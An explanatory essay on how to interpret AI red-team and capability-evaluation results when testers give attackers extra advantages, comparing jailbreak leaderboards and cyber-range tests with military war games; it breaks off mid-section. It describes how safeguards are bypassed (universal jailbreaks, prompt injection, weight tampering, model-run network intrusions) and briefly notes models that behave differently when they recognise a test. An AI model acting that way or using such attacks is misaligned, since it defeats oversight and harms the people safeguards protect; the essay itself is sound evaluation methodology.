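# How to interpret AI red-team results when the attacker was given unrealistic advantages

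## Why testers give attackers more power than real ones have

AI red-teaming tests an AI system by attacking it. The red team, the people or programs assigned to attack, looks for weaknesses before malicious attackers find them. The name comes from American war games, in which a blue team faced an enemy red team. Computer-security specialists adopted it for staged break-ins, and AI developers borrowed it from them, according to a 2025 account by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Companies, government institutes and independent researchers now publish red-team results, and the striking ones reach the news.

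In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that two leading models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, "each broke for under $300". That figure is easy to misread because it assumes the attacker already has the toolkit FAR.AI built for the test, which assembled attacks automatically and which the researchers used to run several hundred thousand prompts. It estimates what someone with that toolkit would spend to find a working attack, and FAR.AI cautions that it is not a price anyone would pay on a market.

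On 2 December 2026, news outlets reported on a different sort of test, in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had let AI models attack a simulated computer network. Euronews ran the headline *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026). Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, named the winners as OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The target imitated the network of a company producing sensitive commercial research, according to AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). In the simulated networks that AISI used earlier in the year, the attacker started inside the network and nobody was defending it.

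The testers deliberately gave the attacker help that few criminals could count on. How to interpret such a result depends on what the help was and why the testers gave it.

### The terms

A red-team exercise starts from a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. In a survey of 23 red-teaming tools and related resources, CSET gives the example of a bank vault. A bank worried about burglars gives its hired red team lockpicks and rope, while one worried about a con artist talking an employee into opening the vault gives the team personnel files.

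The lockpicks and the files are affordances. An affordance is anything the test lets the attacker have or do, such as time, attempts, information, tools or a promise that nobody will ban the account. If the bank also gives the team the vault's blueprints and leaves them alone in the building for a month, the team becomes an overpowered adversary, which is a test attacker with more affordances than the real attackers of concern seem to have.

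An AI system's safeguards are any measures meant to stop harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account bans. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked, such as a prompt that gets bomb-making instructions from a chatbot that normally refuses. A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or hacking. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of those requests.

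Five more terms describe what testers hand over, or how hard they push.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Query budget | The number of attempts the attacker may make against the system | The red team gets 10 tries at each harmful request |
| Oracle access | Feedback that real users do not get | The red team sees that a filter scored its prompt 0.68, just under the blocking line of 0.70; a customer sees only an answer or a refusal |
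| White-box access | Access to a model's internal parameters (its weights) as well as its answers | A company lets outside testers study its model's weights |
| Elicitation | The effort to bring out the most a model can do, by prompting, tools, repeated tries or further training | Testers let a model work on a task for five hours instead of ten minutes |
| Scaffold | Software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts | A program lets a chatbot run commands, keep notes and try again after an error |

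Whether one of these advantages is realistic depends on the threat model, because some real attackers already have some of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published, and change it at will. An attacker could get the same access to a model with private weights only if the weights were leaked or stolen.

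### Two kinds of test

In FAR.AI's test, the testers help an outside attacker who is trying to get past a model's safeguards. In AISI's test, the model is the attacker, and the testers help it. People often call both kinds of test "red-teaming," as CSET complains, but testing a system to learn what it can do is usually called capability elicitation.

AISI's cyber ranges help the model in several ways. Experts build a simulated network of computers and services and plant vulnerabilities in it that form a chain of steps. The model starts as an intruder who has just gained access. In mid-2026 the ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alert, and the model got several tries. In tests AISI reported in May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the range "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and the range "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.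 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

A jailbreak is evidence that safeguards failed to block a request they should have blocked, but it is much weaker evidence of how much the answer would help a criminal. Completing a cyber range is evidence of what the model can do on that kind of network, whether or not it would do so for an ordinary customer. When a test measures both safeguards and capability, CSET proposes also running it on a version of the model without safeguards, so that comparing the results shows the safeguards' effect.

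In both kinds of test, the attacker has handicaps as well as advantages. FAR.AI's attacker had a purpose-built toolkit but little skill. An expert who learned from each success would have done better, and for some models that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. AISI's models faced no defenders, yet Euronews reported that the British evaluators called their December results "a floor, not a ceiling". One reason a capability score can be a floor is that evaluations usually cap the computing power a model may use. AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap changes how capable the model appears. The same test can overstate the danger to a well-guarded company and understate what the model could do if an attacker spent more money on computing power.

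### The reasons for overpowering the attacker

The oldest argument is that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. In January 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for an army's cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, in the English version quoted by Gantmann and Akhawe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, was that the system "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". He meant the material part of the system, such as the tables, codebooks and machines, and not the key, the short secret that two correspondents share. He argued that a codebook that many people carry is at risk in every engagement, even if no clerk commits treason. *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering as the ways a system gets out. Claude Shannon later shortened the principle to "The enemy knows the system", as quoted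 on the reference page *Kerckhoffs' Principle*.

Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher must protect messages for longer than the three or four hours some of his opponents thought enough. They reasoned that orders in war soon go stale. He answered that a message from a besieged commander to the army coming to relieve him matters for longer than a day, and that an enemy who has broken one message can instantly read every later one in the same key. A universal jailbreak is similar because the attacker does the work once and can then reuse the result.

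For an AI red team, the principle justifies telling testers how the filters work, but not giving them unlimited attempts or an account that nobody will ban. A ban still works on an attacker who knows all about it. The principle also assumes that the defender keeps some secret that is easy to replace. Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that correspondents could change the key at will, and Gantmann and Akhawe think people often forget this. A content filter has no obvious equivalent of a key, so if its details leak, the developer may have to retrain it. Finally, the principle assumes that a leak is plausible. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, though they warned that security at AI companies may be too weak against sophisticated attackers.

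Testers are also given extra power because they have only weeks, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is in use. Suppose twenty testers work full time for a fortnight, for a total of 1,600 hours. If a thousand hobbyists each spend two hours a month on the same model for a year, they put in 24,000 hours, fifteen times as much. Attacks on this scale are plausible. Bengio and colleagues cite one crowd-sourced effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Showing the red team the filter's scores, or exempting it from account bans, can partly make up for its shorter time.

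Substituting help for time assumes that the help is roughly as useful to testers as the extra time would have been, but no fixed rate converts filter scores into months of guessing. It also assumes that attackers pool what they learn. Some evidently do, since FAR.AI traced the building blocks of some working jailbreaks to public forums and code repositories. Finally, it assumes that attackers in the twelfth month face the same defence the testers faced, which is doubtful for any model its developer keeps updating.

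Attackers' tools also improve after release. Bengio and colleagues describe a "cat and mouse" game in which developers train models against known attacks and adversaries then find new ones. In February 2026 AISI published an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which nobody could have included in a test a year earlier. For tests where the model is the attacker, the improvement comes partly from open-weight models. AISI found in mid-2026 that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that the gap might not stay that small after the latest jumps in capability. Since users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, testing a closed model with its safeguards off may show what anyone could run half a year later.

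This reasoning assumes that attacks improve faster than defences, but the evidence is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report developers' own figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material a model reads. The share of attacks that succeeded within 10 attempts fell across models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained fairly high. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because a company can fix a model it hosts but cannot recall weights people have already downloaded.

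Giving attackers extra power can also save testers work. A real attacker might have any combination of inside information, unlimited attempts, custom tools and freedom from bans, which makes sixteen possible attackers to imitate. If the defence holds against an attacker with all four advantages, the testers can skip the other fifteen. If it fails, they save much less work, because the result does not show which advantages the attack needed. They still have to test the weaker attackers one by one or rule them out by argument.

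The saving also depends on more affordances always making a stronger attacker. In the bank example they don't, because lockpicks are essential to a burglar but would make employees suspicious of a con artist. CSET notes that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does, so an attack may still exist even if the defence held in testing. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one by its method would cost more than $14,000, but it cautioned that this did not certify the models as safe.

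### Forecast and dismissal

Test results can be mistaken for real-world rates. Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 attempts, but all ten were on one simulated network with no defenders, where the model started with access. The result does not mean that it would defeat six in ten company networks. FAR.AI's lowest price for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain was $58, but that excludes the work of building the toolkit, so it does not mean that anyone with $58 can have one. When AISI published its first report on trends in AI capability, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) warned that "these are controlled tests, not real-world use". Military planners similarly distinguish a war game that stress-tests a plan from a forecast of how the war will go.

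The opposite mistake is to dismiss the tests because no criminal has FAR.AI's toolkit and no serious company leaves its network unguarded. FAR.AI used the toolkit to find gaps that already existed in Grok's safeguards, partly with material that it says a person could find in about fifteen minutes of searching. A skilled attacker might find the same gaps without the toolkit. The lack of defenders is a more serious objection because it changes what the model is up against, but how much it matters depends on the target. AISI describes its ranges as small, undefended enterprise networks, which is a fair description of a small firm's network when nobody is monitoring it.

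## What war games are for, and why their outcomes are not forecasts

In a war game, people on opposing sides of a simulated conflict make decisions and then face the consequences. The modern form began in Prussia, where the von Reisswitzes, father and son, combined casualty tables and dice with terrain models, and later with maps. In 1824 the chief of the Prussian general staff saw the son's version and recommended it to the whole army. In the two centuries since, military writers have considered what a defeat in a war game is evidence of, and much of what they concluded also applies to AI red-teaming.

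### Training, testing and exploring

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes three main uses for war games. Education and training games let people practise command and make mistakes safely. Planning games test a plan against an opponent to find risks the planners missed. Executive decision-making games explore more open problems, such as how a crisis might develop or how a force should adapt to a new technology.

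NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, a guide for practitioners and not an official NATO publication, divides war games into two categories. In a learning game the players learn by making decisions, while in an analytic game other people learn by studying the players' decisions. If an ambush destroys a commander's force, the instructor in a learning game wants to know whether the commander now understands why. An analyst would want to know whether any commander following the same plan would have left the same opening.

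Most games do a bit of both, but designers usually have to put one purpose first. The British handbook quotes Francis McHugh, who wrote in 1966 that in practice it was better to aim a game at giving commanders either experience or information. Haffa and Patton (2001) concluded in *Wargames*, from their time as players and assessors in the US services' large annual games, that no single game can train fighters, inform outsiders, test concepts and evaluate future forces equally well.

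The different purposes of war games make conflicting demands on the enemy. A staff that needs practice in landing troops has to reach the beach, so the controllers may forbid the enemy to sink the transports. To test whether the landing plan works, they must leave the enemy free to sink them. Trying to do both at once can go badly, as it did in the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002. NATO Allied Command Transformation accepts that organisers will often restrict the opposing force to suit a game's objectives. Sometimes organisers restrict the friendly side instead, to study the adversary's decisions.

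Perla and McGrady write in *Why Wargaming Works* (2011) that "no one form of wargame can meet all our needs." They recommend role-playing games for the emotional pressure of dealing with other people, board games for seeing how the rules turn decisions into results, and computer games for recording and repeating what happened.

The term "red team" can mislead readers who come from AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines a red team as a group that challenges an organisation's plans, ideas and assumptions, and calls the people who play the enemy a red cell. By those definitions, FAR.AI's attackers were a red cell, since they tried to break the safeguards the developers had built. A red team in the British sense might have asked whether the developers were guarding against the right thing. The ministry's list of uses for red teaming includes stress-testing a plan,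 uncovering biases and finding flaws in logic, but not forecasting.

### Prediction and repetition

The UK Ministry of Defence's wargaming handbook says that "wargames are not predictive." A game can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. Players' choices and dice rolls vary, so one game produces only one of a range of possible outcomes, and nobody has measured that range. NATO's handbook makes the same point and adds that war games alone cannot validate a plan. Both handbooks advise sponsors who want a number to use another method, or at least to combine the game with one.

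Repeating a game helps up to a point. The ministry thinks that several games with different players, scenarios or starting conditions support firmer conclusions than one game. It describes a game that the American arms maker FMC commissioned about a possible merger with a division of General Dynamics. The players concluded that a different company would make a better partner. FMC's head, who had spent two years on the merger idea, kept demanding that they think again, but eventually accepted their answer after they replayed the game several times with different assumptions and got the same result.

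Even so, a few replays are far too few for a statistical sample. Perla and McGrady say that a game played in person cannot be replicated like a Monte Carlo experiment, in which a computer runs one model many times with different random draws and counts the results. Human players also remember the last game, so they begin the next one knowing things they didn't know the first time.

People also act on what a game shows them, which can keep its outcome from coming true. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson of the British Army ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 vessels were operating by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days, by which time Germany had won. The British then reworked their plans for mobilising and crossing, and in 1914 their troops arrived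 in time to matter. The ministry gives the game much of the credit, which may be too much, since a lot else changed in those nine years.

Admiral Chester Nimitz told the US Naval War College in 1950 that players there had fought the war with Japan "in so many different ways" that nothing in it had been a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. People who think war games can forecast usually cite this remark, but someone who has played many versions of a war will probably have seen something like the real one without having known which version it would be. Daugherty (2026), a director of wargaming at the US Army War College, thinks those games were valuable for the judgement they developed, not for their accuracy.

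Perla and McGrady argue that designers should explore future events by their consequences instead of trying to rank them by probability, so that leaders are ready for whatever comes. This is a good argument for harsh scenarios, but Perla and McGrady also show how such a scenario can mislead. In June 2001, a group of former senior officials played Dark Winter, a two-day game about a smallpox attack on the United States, with former senator Sam Nunn playing the president. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which made the epidemic almost unstoppable. Nunn later told Congress that the country was unprepared and that the players had been desperate.

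The players' distress was real, but the designers had built its cause into the game. Perla and McGrady consider the infection rate a plain mistake and think a smaller outbreak could have put the players under similar stress. Dark Winter could show how officials behave when an epidemic spreads faster than they can contain it, but not that a smallpox attack would cause such an epidemic, because the designers had assumed that at the start.

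### Stress-testing a commander

The US Army's National Training Center, at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert, is built around an unusually strong opponent. Visiting army units spend a few weeks fighting mock battles against a resident opposing force. The residents fight there repeatedly and know the ground, which the visitors may never have seen. Few real enemies would have as much practice fighting American units on one piece of land.

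Not everyone would call this a war game. Hanson (2016), in *Improving Operational Wargaming*, excludes field exercises such as those at the center because they develop tactical skill and real-time command rather than test an operational plan. Caffrey (2000), in *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming*, counts any exercise with a thinking opponent, such as the US Air Force's Red Flag. Whatever it is called, the exercise is meant to train people, and that purpose matters when interpreting its result. A commander whose scouts miss an ambush in the desert can find out why and come home with soldiers who know what to fix.

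A unit's defeat at the center does not predict its defeat in war. In war, the unit will probably face a different enemy, which may not know the ground as well as the opponent at the center did. The unit will also fight as part of a larger force, with a different mission. If the training works, it will be better by then than it was when it lost.

A strong opponent also makes a defeat less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that the resident force beats 90% of the units that would go on to do badly in war and 80% of those that would do well, and that the two groups are equally common. A defeat then raises the chance that a unit belongs to the weaker group from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. A victory is more informative, because it raises the chance that the unit belongs to the better group from 50% to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%. An observer who wants to know what to fix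 will therefore learn much more from how the unit lost than from the fact that it lost.

Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, relied on the same asymmetry. On his training trips he had a group of officers agree on a plan against an invasion. He then split them into two equal teams, with the most senior general present leading the invaders. According to Caffrey, Moltke believed that a plan that succeeded against some of Prussia's best strategists would probably succeed against anyone else's. He would have learned less from a failure, just as AI testers do when they start with the strongest attacker.

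Under Kaiser Wilhelm II the same trips lost their value. The Kaiser presented his plan as perfect before anyone else had spoken, and every officer wanted to be on his side, which always won. Because his opponents did not dare to beat him, these victories were evidence only of his rank.

### The games before Midway

In early May 1942, Japanese naval commanders met aboard the battleship *Yamato* to war-game their planned attack on Midway, a small atoll in the central Pacific. They hoped to draw out the American aircraft carriers and destroy them. Their plan assumed that the American fleet would stay at Pearl Harbor until the attack began and then need three days to arrive. Admiral Matome Ugaki, chief of staff to fleet commander Isoroku Yamamoto, was the head umpire.

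Hanson describes two occasions when officials overruled events in the game. In the first, the officer playing the Americans brought their carriers up much earlier than expected, attacked the Japanese carriers from an exposed flank, and badly damaged them. An umpire ruled this "impossible" and removed the threat, although the American player pleaded in tears. In the second, an umpire ruled that bombers based on Midway had scored nine hits and sunk two Japanese carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which saved *Akagi*. He later brought a carrier back for the next stage of the campaign, though Hanson's account is inconsistent about which one.

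A month later the American carriers attacked at almost the same time and place as in the game, and the Japanese lost *Akagi*, *Kaga* and two more carriers. The game can therefore look like a correct prediction that the umpires discarded. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, whose history of the battle Hanson uses heavily, attribute the revival of the sunken carrier to hubris.

As a forecast, though, the game was partly right by luck. The American fleet was in position because its codebreakers had read Japanese messages, and Hanson does not blame Yamamoto for failing to suspect this. The ruling on the bombers got the method of attack wrong, since high-level bombing rarely hit ships and dive-bombers did the fatal damage in the battle. Hanson therefore thinks Ugaki was entitled to change the result, and may have been correcting a fault in the rules. In his view, the planners' "unforgivable error"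 was never working out what to do if American aircraft caught their carriers by surprise.

This second reading seems better because it does not depend on how likely the surprise was. The game had shown that Japanese carriers were vulnerable to an attack from the flank while their aircraft were away bombing Midway. Yamamoto saw this, and at the end of the games he asked what the carrier force would do in that position. Its air officer answered with a slogan that meant roughly "We'll wipe them out!" Yamamoto then ordered the force to keep half of its level bombers back, armed with torpedoes, but it did not follow the order in the battle. After the defeat, Ugaki wrote in his diary that they had not studied what to do if enemy aircraft appeared on a flank during an attack.

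In September 1941 the same navy played a war game of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The officer playing the Americans sent out thorough patrols, disrupted both waves of the attack and sank two Japanese carriers. The planners accepted the result and changed the route so that the fleet would approach from the north and make its final run at night. In a replay under the new plan, the Japanese found the American carriers in port and destroyed or badly damaged three, while losing one of their own. In the real attack, the American carriers were at sea and the Japanese lost no carriers. The replay was wrong about important details, but the games had improved the plan. Even after the games, the planners had not decided what to do if the American carriers were absent.

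Umpires sometimes moderate a game by pushing extreme results towards the average, and the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook warns that this can hide how vulnerable a plan is to chance and bad luck. In the Midway case, nine hits may have been too many, but a plan that collapses after nine hits deserves a discussion before anyone reduces them to three. Haffa and Patton similarly suggest asking, after any game in which a force broke under stress, whether the organisers learned from the failure or explained it away as an anomaly.

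### Can a war game test a hypothesis?

Some military writers think the doctrine understates what war games can do. Murphy (2017), in *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, agrees that games are good for training, education and generating ideas, but rejects the common belief that they cannot test hypotheses. Murphy, an Air Force officer with a doctorate in mathematics, is replying mainly to Robert Rubel, formerly of the Naval War College. Rubel had objected that games differ too much for analysts to pool their results, unless the games are designed for that purpose, and that players do things they would not do in a real war.

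Murphy answers that these objections would rule out too much. Political scientists have established methods for testing theories by comparing case studies that differ in time, place and culture, and psychologists learn from experiments with artificial stakes. Murphy suspects that the critics expect proof, which even a laboratory experiment does not provide. He prefers the view of the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wanted researchers to report how strongly their data counted for or against a claim and then combine this with other evidence. On that view, a war game is one more piece of evidence, and a single surprising result need not overturn a theory, but enough of them might.

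Murphy is right that a game can count as evidence, and the official position is closer to his than he suggests. NATO Allied Command Transformation lists testing a hypothesis among the uses of an analytic game. A single game can refute a sweeping claim. For example, if planners insist that no enemy could reach their carriers undetected, and a player does so with forces and rules the planners accept as realistic, they need to change their plan or find a better argument for it.

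The comparison with case studies is weaker. A case study examines something that happened in the world, even if the record is messy. A game's outcome depends partly on rules its designers wrote, so it can simply reflect their assumptions, as Dark Winter's did. Twenty games that used the same wrong infection rate would produce similar results, all of them wrong. The comparison with psychology works better, since a game records real people's decisions. But psychologists usually test many people under controlled conditions, and few organisations can assemble twenty groups of generals.

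During the Second World War, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit used games to study how German submarines were attacking convoys at night. The results suggested that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships to fire, although the navy had supposed they fired from outside the convoy. The games' hypothesis turned out to be correct. The games had made it credible, but only evidence from the Atlantic could confirm it.

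A game's outcome is still not a forecast. There can be strong evidence that a plan has a weakness but almost no evidence of how often an enemy will exploit it. Murphy's argument supports claims that a plan has a weakness, but he does not say that a game can show how often it will be exploited.

### What carries over to AI, and what does not

Automated testing removes some of the obstacles that stop war games from showing how often an outcome occurs. A tester can reset a model to exactly the same state and attack it thousands of times, without assembling human players for each run. Earlier attempts do not affect later ones unless the tester lets them. By NATO's definition, such a test is not a war game, because no human players make decisions in it. It is closer to the Monte Carlo experiment that Perla and McGrady contrast with games.

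Hanson uses a scale from John Hanley, a former American intelligence official, that helps to show why this is useful. One end covers problems that a calculation can solve. The middle covers problems governed by chance but with known starting conditions, where repeated runs of a model are informative. For example, analysts who know the forces on both sides and the expected rate of losses can estimate how many ships a missile salvo will damage. The far end covers problems such as war itself, where people do not know the starting conditions or how the parts will interact.

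A fixed attack on a fixed AI system can be repeated, and as in any experiment, repetition narrows the uncertainty about the result. If an attack works in 6 of 10 independent attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 26% to 88%. If it works in 600 of 1,000, the interval shrinks to between 57% and 63%, a precision that no series of war games has approached.

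But the precision applies only to the attacker, system and conditions tested. After a thousand attempts with FAR.AI's toolkit, a tester would know a good deal about that toolkit, but not how many criminals could build something similar, what they would want, or whether they would give up after losing three accounts. Those questions belong at the far end of Hanley's scale, and repeating the same attack would not answer them.

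Even a very exact result can go out of date. Grierson's crossing times no longer applied once the British Army changed its plans, and a jailbreak's success rate no longer applies to a model once the developer has blocked that jailbreak.

AI developers face almost the same temptation as the umpire. A developer who dismisses a failure because the attacker had unrealistic advantages may be right about the attacker, just as Ugaki may have been right about the bombers, but the weakness still needs to be investigated.

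## Choosing the claim the test is meant to support

Even after a red team has shown that a developer's safeguards can be bypassed, the developer may be right to doubt that any criminal ever will bypass them. Red-team results are used to support four different claims, and giving the attacker an advantage can strengthen a test of one claim but invalidate a test of another.

An existence claim is that a failure can happen at all, for example that some prompt gets bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot. A bound claim is that weaker attackers will do no better than the one in the test. A capability claim is that a model can do something with specified help, and a forecast is that something will happen at a certain rate in the real world.

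| Claim | Example | Affordances that help | What spoils it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some prompt gets past this filter | Anything that speeds up the search, such as unlimited attempts, filter scores or knowledge of the design | Changing the thing under test, for example by switching off the filter |
| Bound | Nobody with less access than this team will get past the filter | Everything the weaker attackers have and more, including time, money and a variety of skills | Limits that real attackers do not face, such as a short deadline or a single permitted method |
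| Capability | The model can break into this network with these tools | Tools, repeated attempts, further training and disabled safeguards, if the claim mentions them | Help that the claim leaves out, such as a hint about where the vulnerability is |
| Forecast | Criminals will get past the filter about twice a month this year | Only what real attackers have, in realistic proportions | Any advantage that real attackers lack, and any handicap that they do not have |

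Unlimited attempts, for instance, help when testing an existence claim but are a serious problem in a forecast. Even a test of an existence claim needs some rules. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a tester could paste harmful text into a chatbot and ask the model to repeat it. The output would be harmful, but the tester would learn nothing about the model's weaknesses.

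### What can happen and what will

One successful attack proves an existence claim, but failed attacks never refute one. Herley (2016) makes this point about computer security in general in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. He had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. There are only about 309 million such passwords, so an attacker with unlimited guesses would find the right one. Yet anyone who had forecast a break-in within those fifteen years would have been wrong, perhaps because the retailer limited the number of guesses or because nobody tried.

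A forecast also has to name a period. If someone predicts that the password will be guessed but does not say when, a year without a correct guess does not count against the prediction. Herley concludes from this that evidence of a new attack can always justify adding a defence, but no observation can justify removing one, because the disaster it prevents might still happen. A developer who reads every existence result as a forecast will therefore keep adding filters and have no good way to rank them.

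Capability claims are lopsided in the same way, because a model's score is only a lower bound on what it can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in a test called CyberSecEval 2. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several. The 5% score described the model with its original scaffold, so a capability claim has to state what help the model had.

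### The one-sided logic of a strong attacker

For a bound claim, the useful result is a failed attack, because if a strong attacker fails, weaker ones should fail too. If the strong attacker succeeds, we still know almost nothing about the weaker attackers' chances.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) uses this reasoning to defend testing machine-learning systems against powerful attackers. A system that fails once in a billion uses will almost certainly pass a million random trials, which have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure. If a powerful attacker searches for the failure and cannot find it, that is strong evidence that bad luck will not produce it either. By the same logic, a system that withstands attackers with white-box access should withstand attackers without it, but the reverse does not follow.

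The argument assumes that extra power never makes an attacker less successful, and that the testers found something close to the best attack their power allowed. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes simple ways researchers could check the second assumption for image classifiers. Attacks with more computing power should do better. An attacker who may change the image without limit should always win, since they could swap in a different picture, so a loss meant something was wrong with the test.

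Language models have no such easy check. Schwinn and colleagues report that even attackers with no limits on their prompts could not break the models without considerable manual effort, so an attack may fail because the search was poor. Rando and colleagues add that the best attacks now often come from human experts rather than from programs that use the model's weights to optimise a prompt, so a team that has the weights but relies on such a program could be a weaker attacker than a skilled person with only chat access.

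Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how often the assumption held. They took 65 versions of a small Llama 3 model from which developers had tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge, and attacked each one by retraining it on a few examples and, separately, by prompting alone. The better of two retraining attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The retraining attacks matched or beat a private prompt attack from AISI, which most of the researchers had no access to, on only 60.

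The private attack is the fairer test, because real attackers also use methods that the testers have not seen. A bound based on the stronger attacker would have held for 60 of the 65 models and been wrong for five. That proportion can't be treated as a general rate of reliability, because the models amount to far fewer than 65 independent cases. All of them descended from one original, and 64 were snapshots from training with eight removal methods.

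A small team can also miss what a crowd would find. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bug-bounty programme in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a model guarded by prototype filters. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's later public challenge drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

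The two events differed in their tasks as well as in the size of the crowd, but size alone can matter. Suppose one attacker in 300 would think of the approach that works. A team of ten then has about a 3% chance of including such a person, compared with 46% for a group of 183 and 68% for a group of 339. Filter scores may help the team of ten refine an idea, but they will not necessarily lead the team to the right one.

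Narrow instructions can weaken a red-team test more than a small team does. Much research on jailbreaks looks for a single message that makes a chatbot misbehave, but few real attackers stop at one message. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained to resist such messages remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation. An expert with unlimited computing power who may send only one message could therefore fail where an ordinary user would succeed by replying to the chatbot's answers. The expert's failure supports a bound only on what other attackers could achieve with one message.

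Too little testing time also weakens an upper bound on what attackers could do, which is one reason testers get extra help. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not a nation state, and they suggest giving evaluators advantages such as a copy of the model without safety training. A bound that depends on such help no longer holds once the weights leak, because attackers could then gain the same advantage.

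### How far a result should change anyone's mind

A strong attacker sometimes fails against an unsafe system, and a weak one sometimes succeeds by luck. The one-sided logic ignores this, but a likelihood ratio can account for it. The ratio is the probability of seeing a result if the system is unsafe, divided by the probability of seeing it if the system is acceptable. Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

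Suppose "unsafe" means ordinary criminals could get serious help from the system, and "acceptable" means they could not, though an expert might. Two attackers, with success rates invented for illustration, would then provide very different evidence.

| Attacker | Success rate on an unsafe system | Success rate on an acceptable system | Success multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by | Failure multiplies them by |
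|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpowered | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.2 |
| Weak | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.81 |

Someone who starts at 50% should move to 51% if the overpowered attacker succeeds and to 17% if it fails. With the weak attacker, they should move to 95% after a success and only to 45% after a failure. News that an expert team broke a chatbot should therefore barely change this person's estimate, but news that a casual user did so should alarm them.

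The overpowered attacker's failure is strong evidence, but testers will seldom see it. Starting from even odds, they would see this attacker fail only 3% of the time, while they would see the weak attacker succeed 10.5% of the time. A tester who can run only one of these attackers should therefore consider how likely each result is, as well as how strong the evidence would be.

The figures also depend on what "unsafe" means. If a system is unsafe whenever a working jailbreak exists, the expert team's success proves that this one is unsafe. But that same success can provide almost no evidence about what ordinary criminals could do.

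*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out this approach for red-teaming in general. In the extreme case, an attack procedure succeeds at a rate of 0.9 against both safe and unsafe systems. The success ratio (0.9 ÷ 0.9) and the failure ratio (0.1 ÷ 0.1) are then both 1, so neither a success nor a failure is evidence of which kind of system the testers have. A published attack success rate usually covers only the system under test, so readers cannot tell how the procedure would have done against a system of the other kind.

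To estimate the missing rates, testers need systems they already know to be dangerous or acceptable. Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. If a procedure gets the harmful output from the control only one time in five, its failure on a new model means little. Kaur says AI companies routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their procedures succeed on them. The success rate on acceptable systems is harder to estimate, because testers must first agree that a system is acceptable. The control can also mislead testers if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

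#### The evidential ceiling

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds, given a fixed testing budget. Each test has one ceiling for evidence of safety and another for evidence of danger. For a fixed list of prompts, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a result with no harmful answers.

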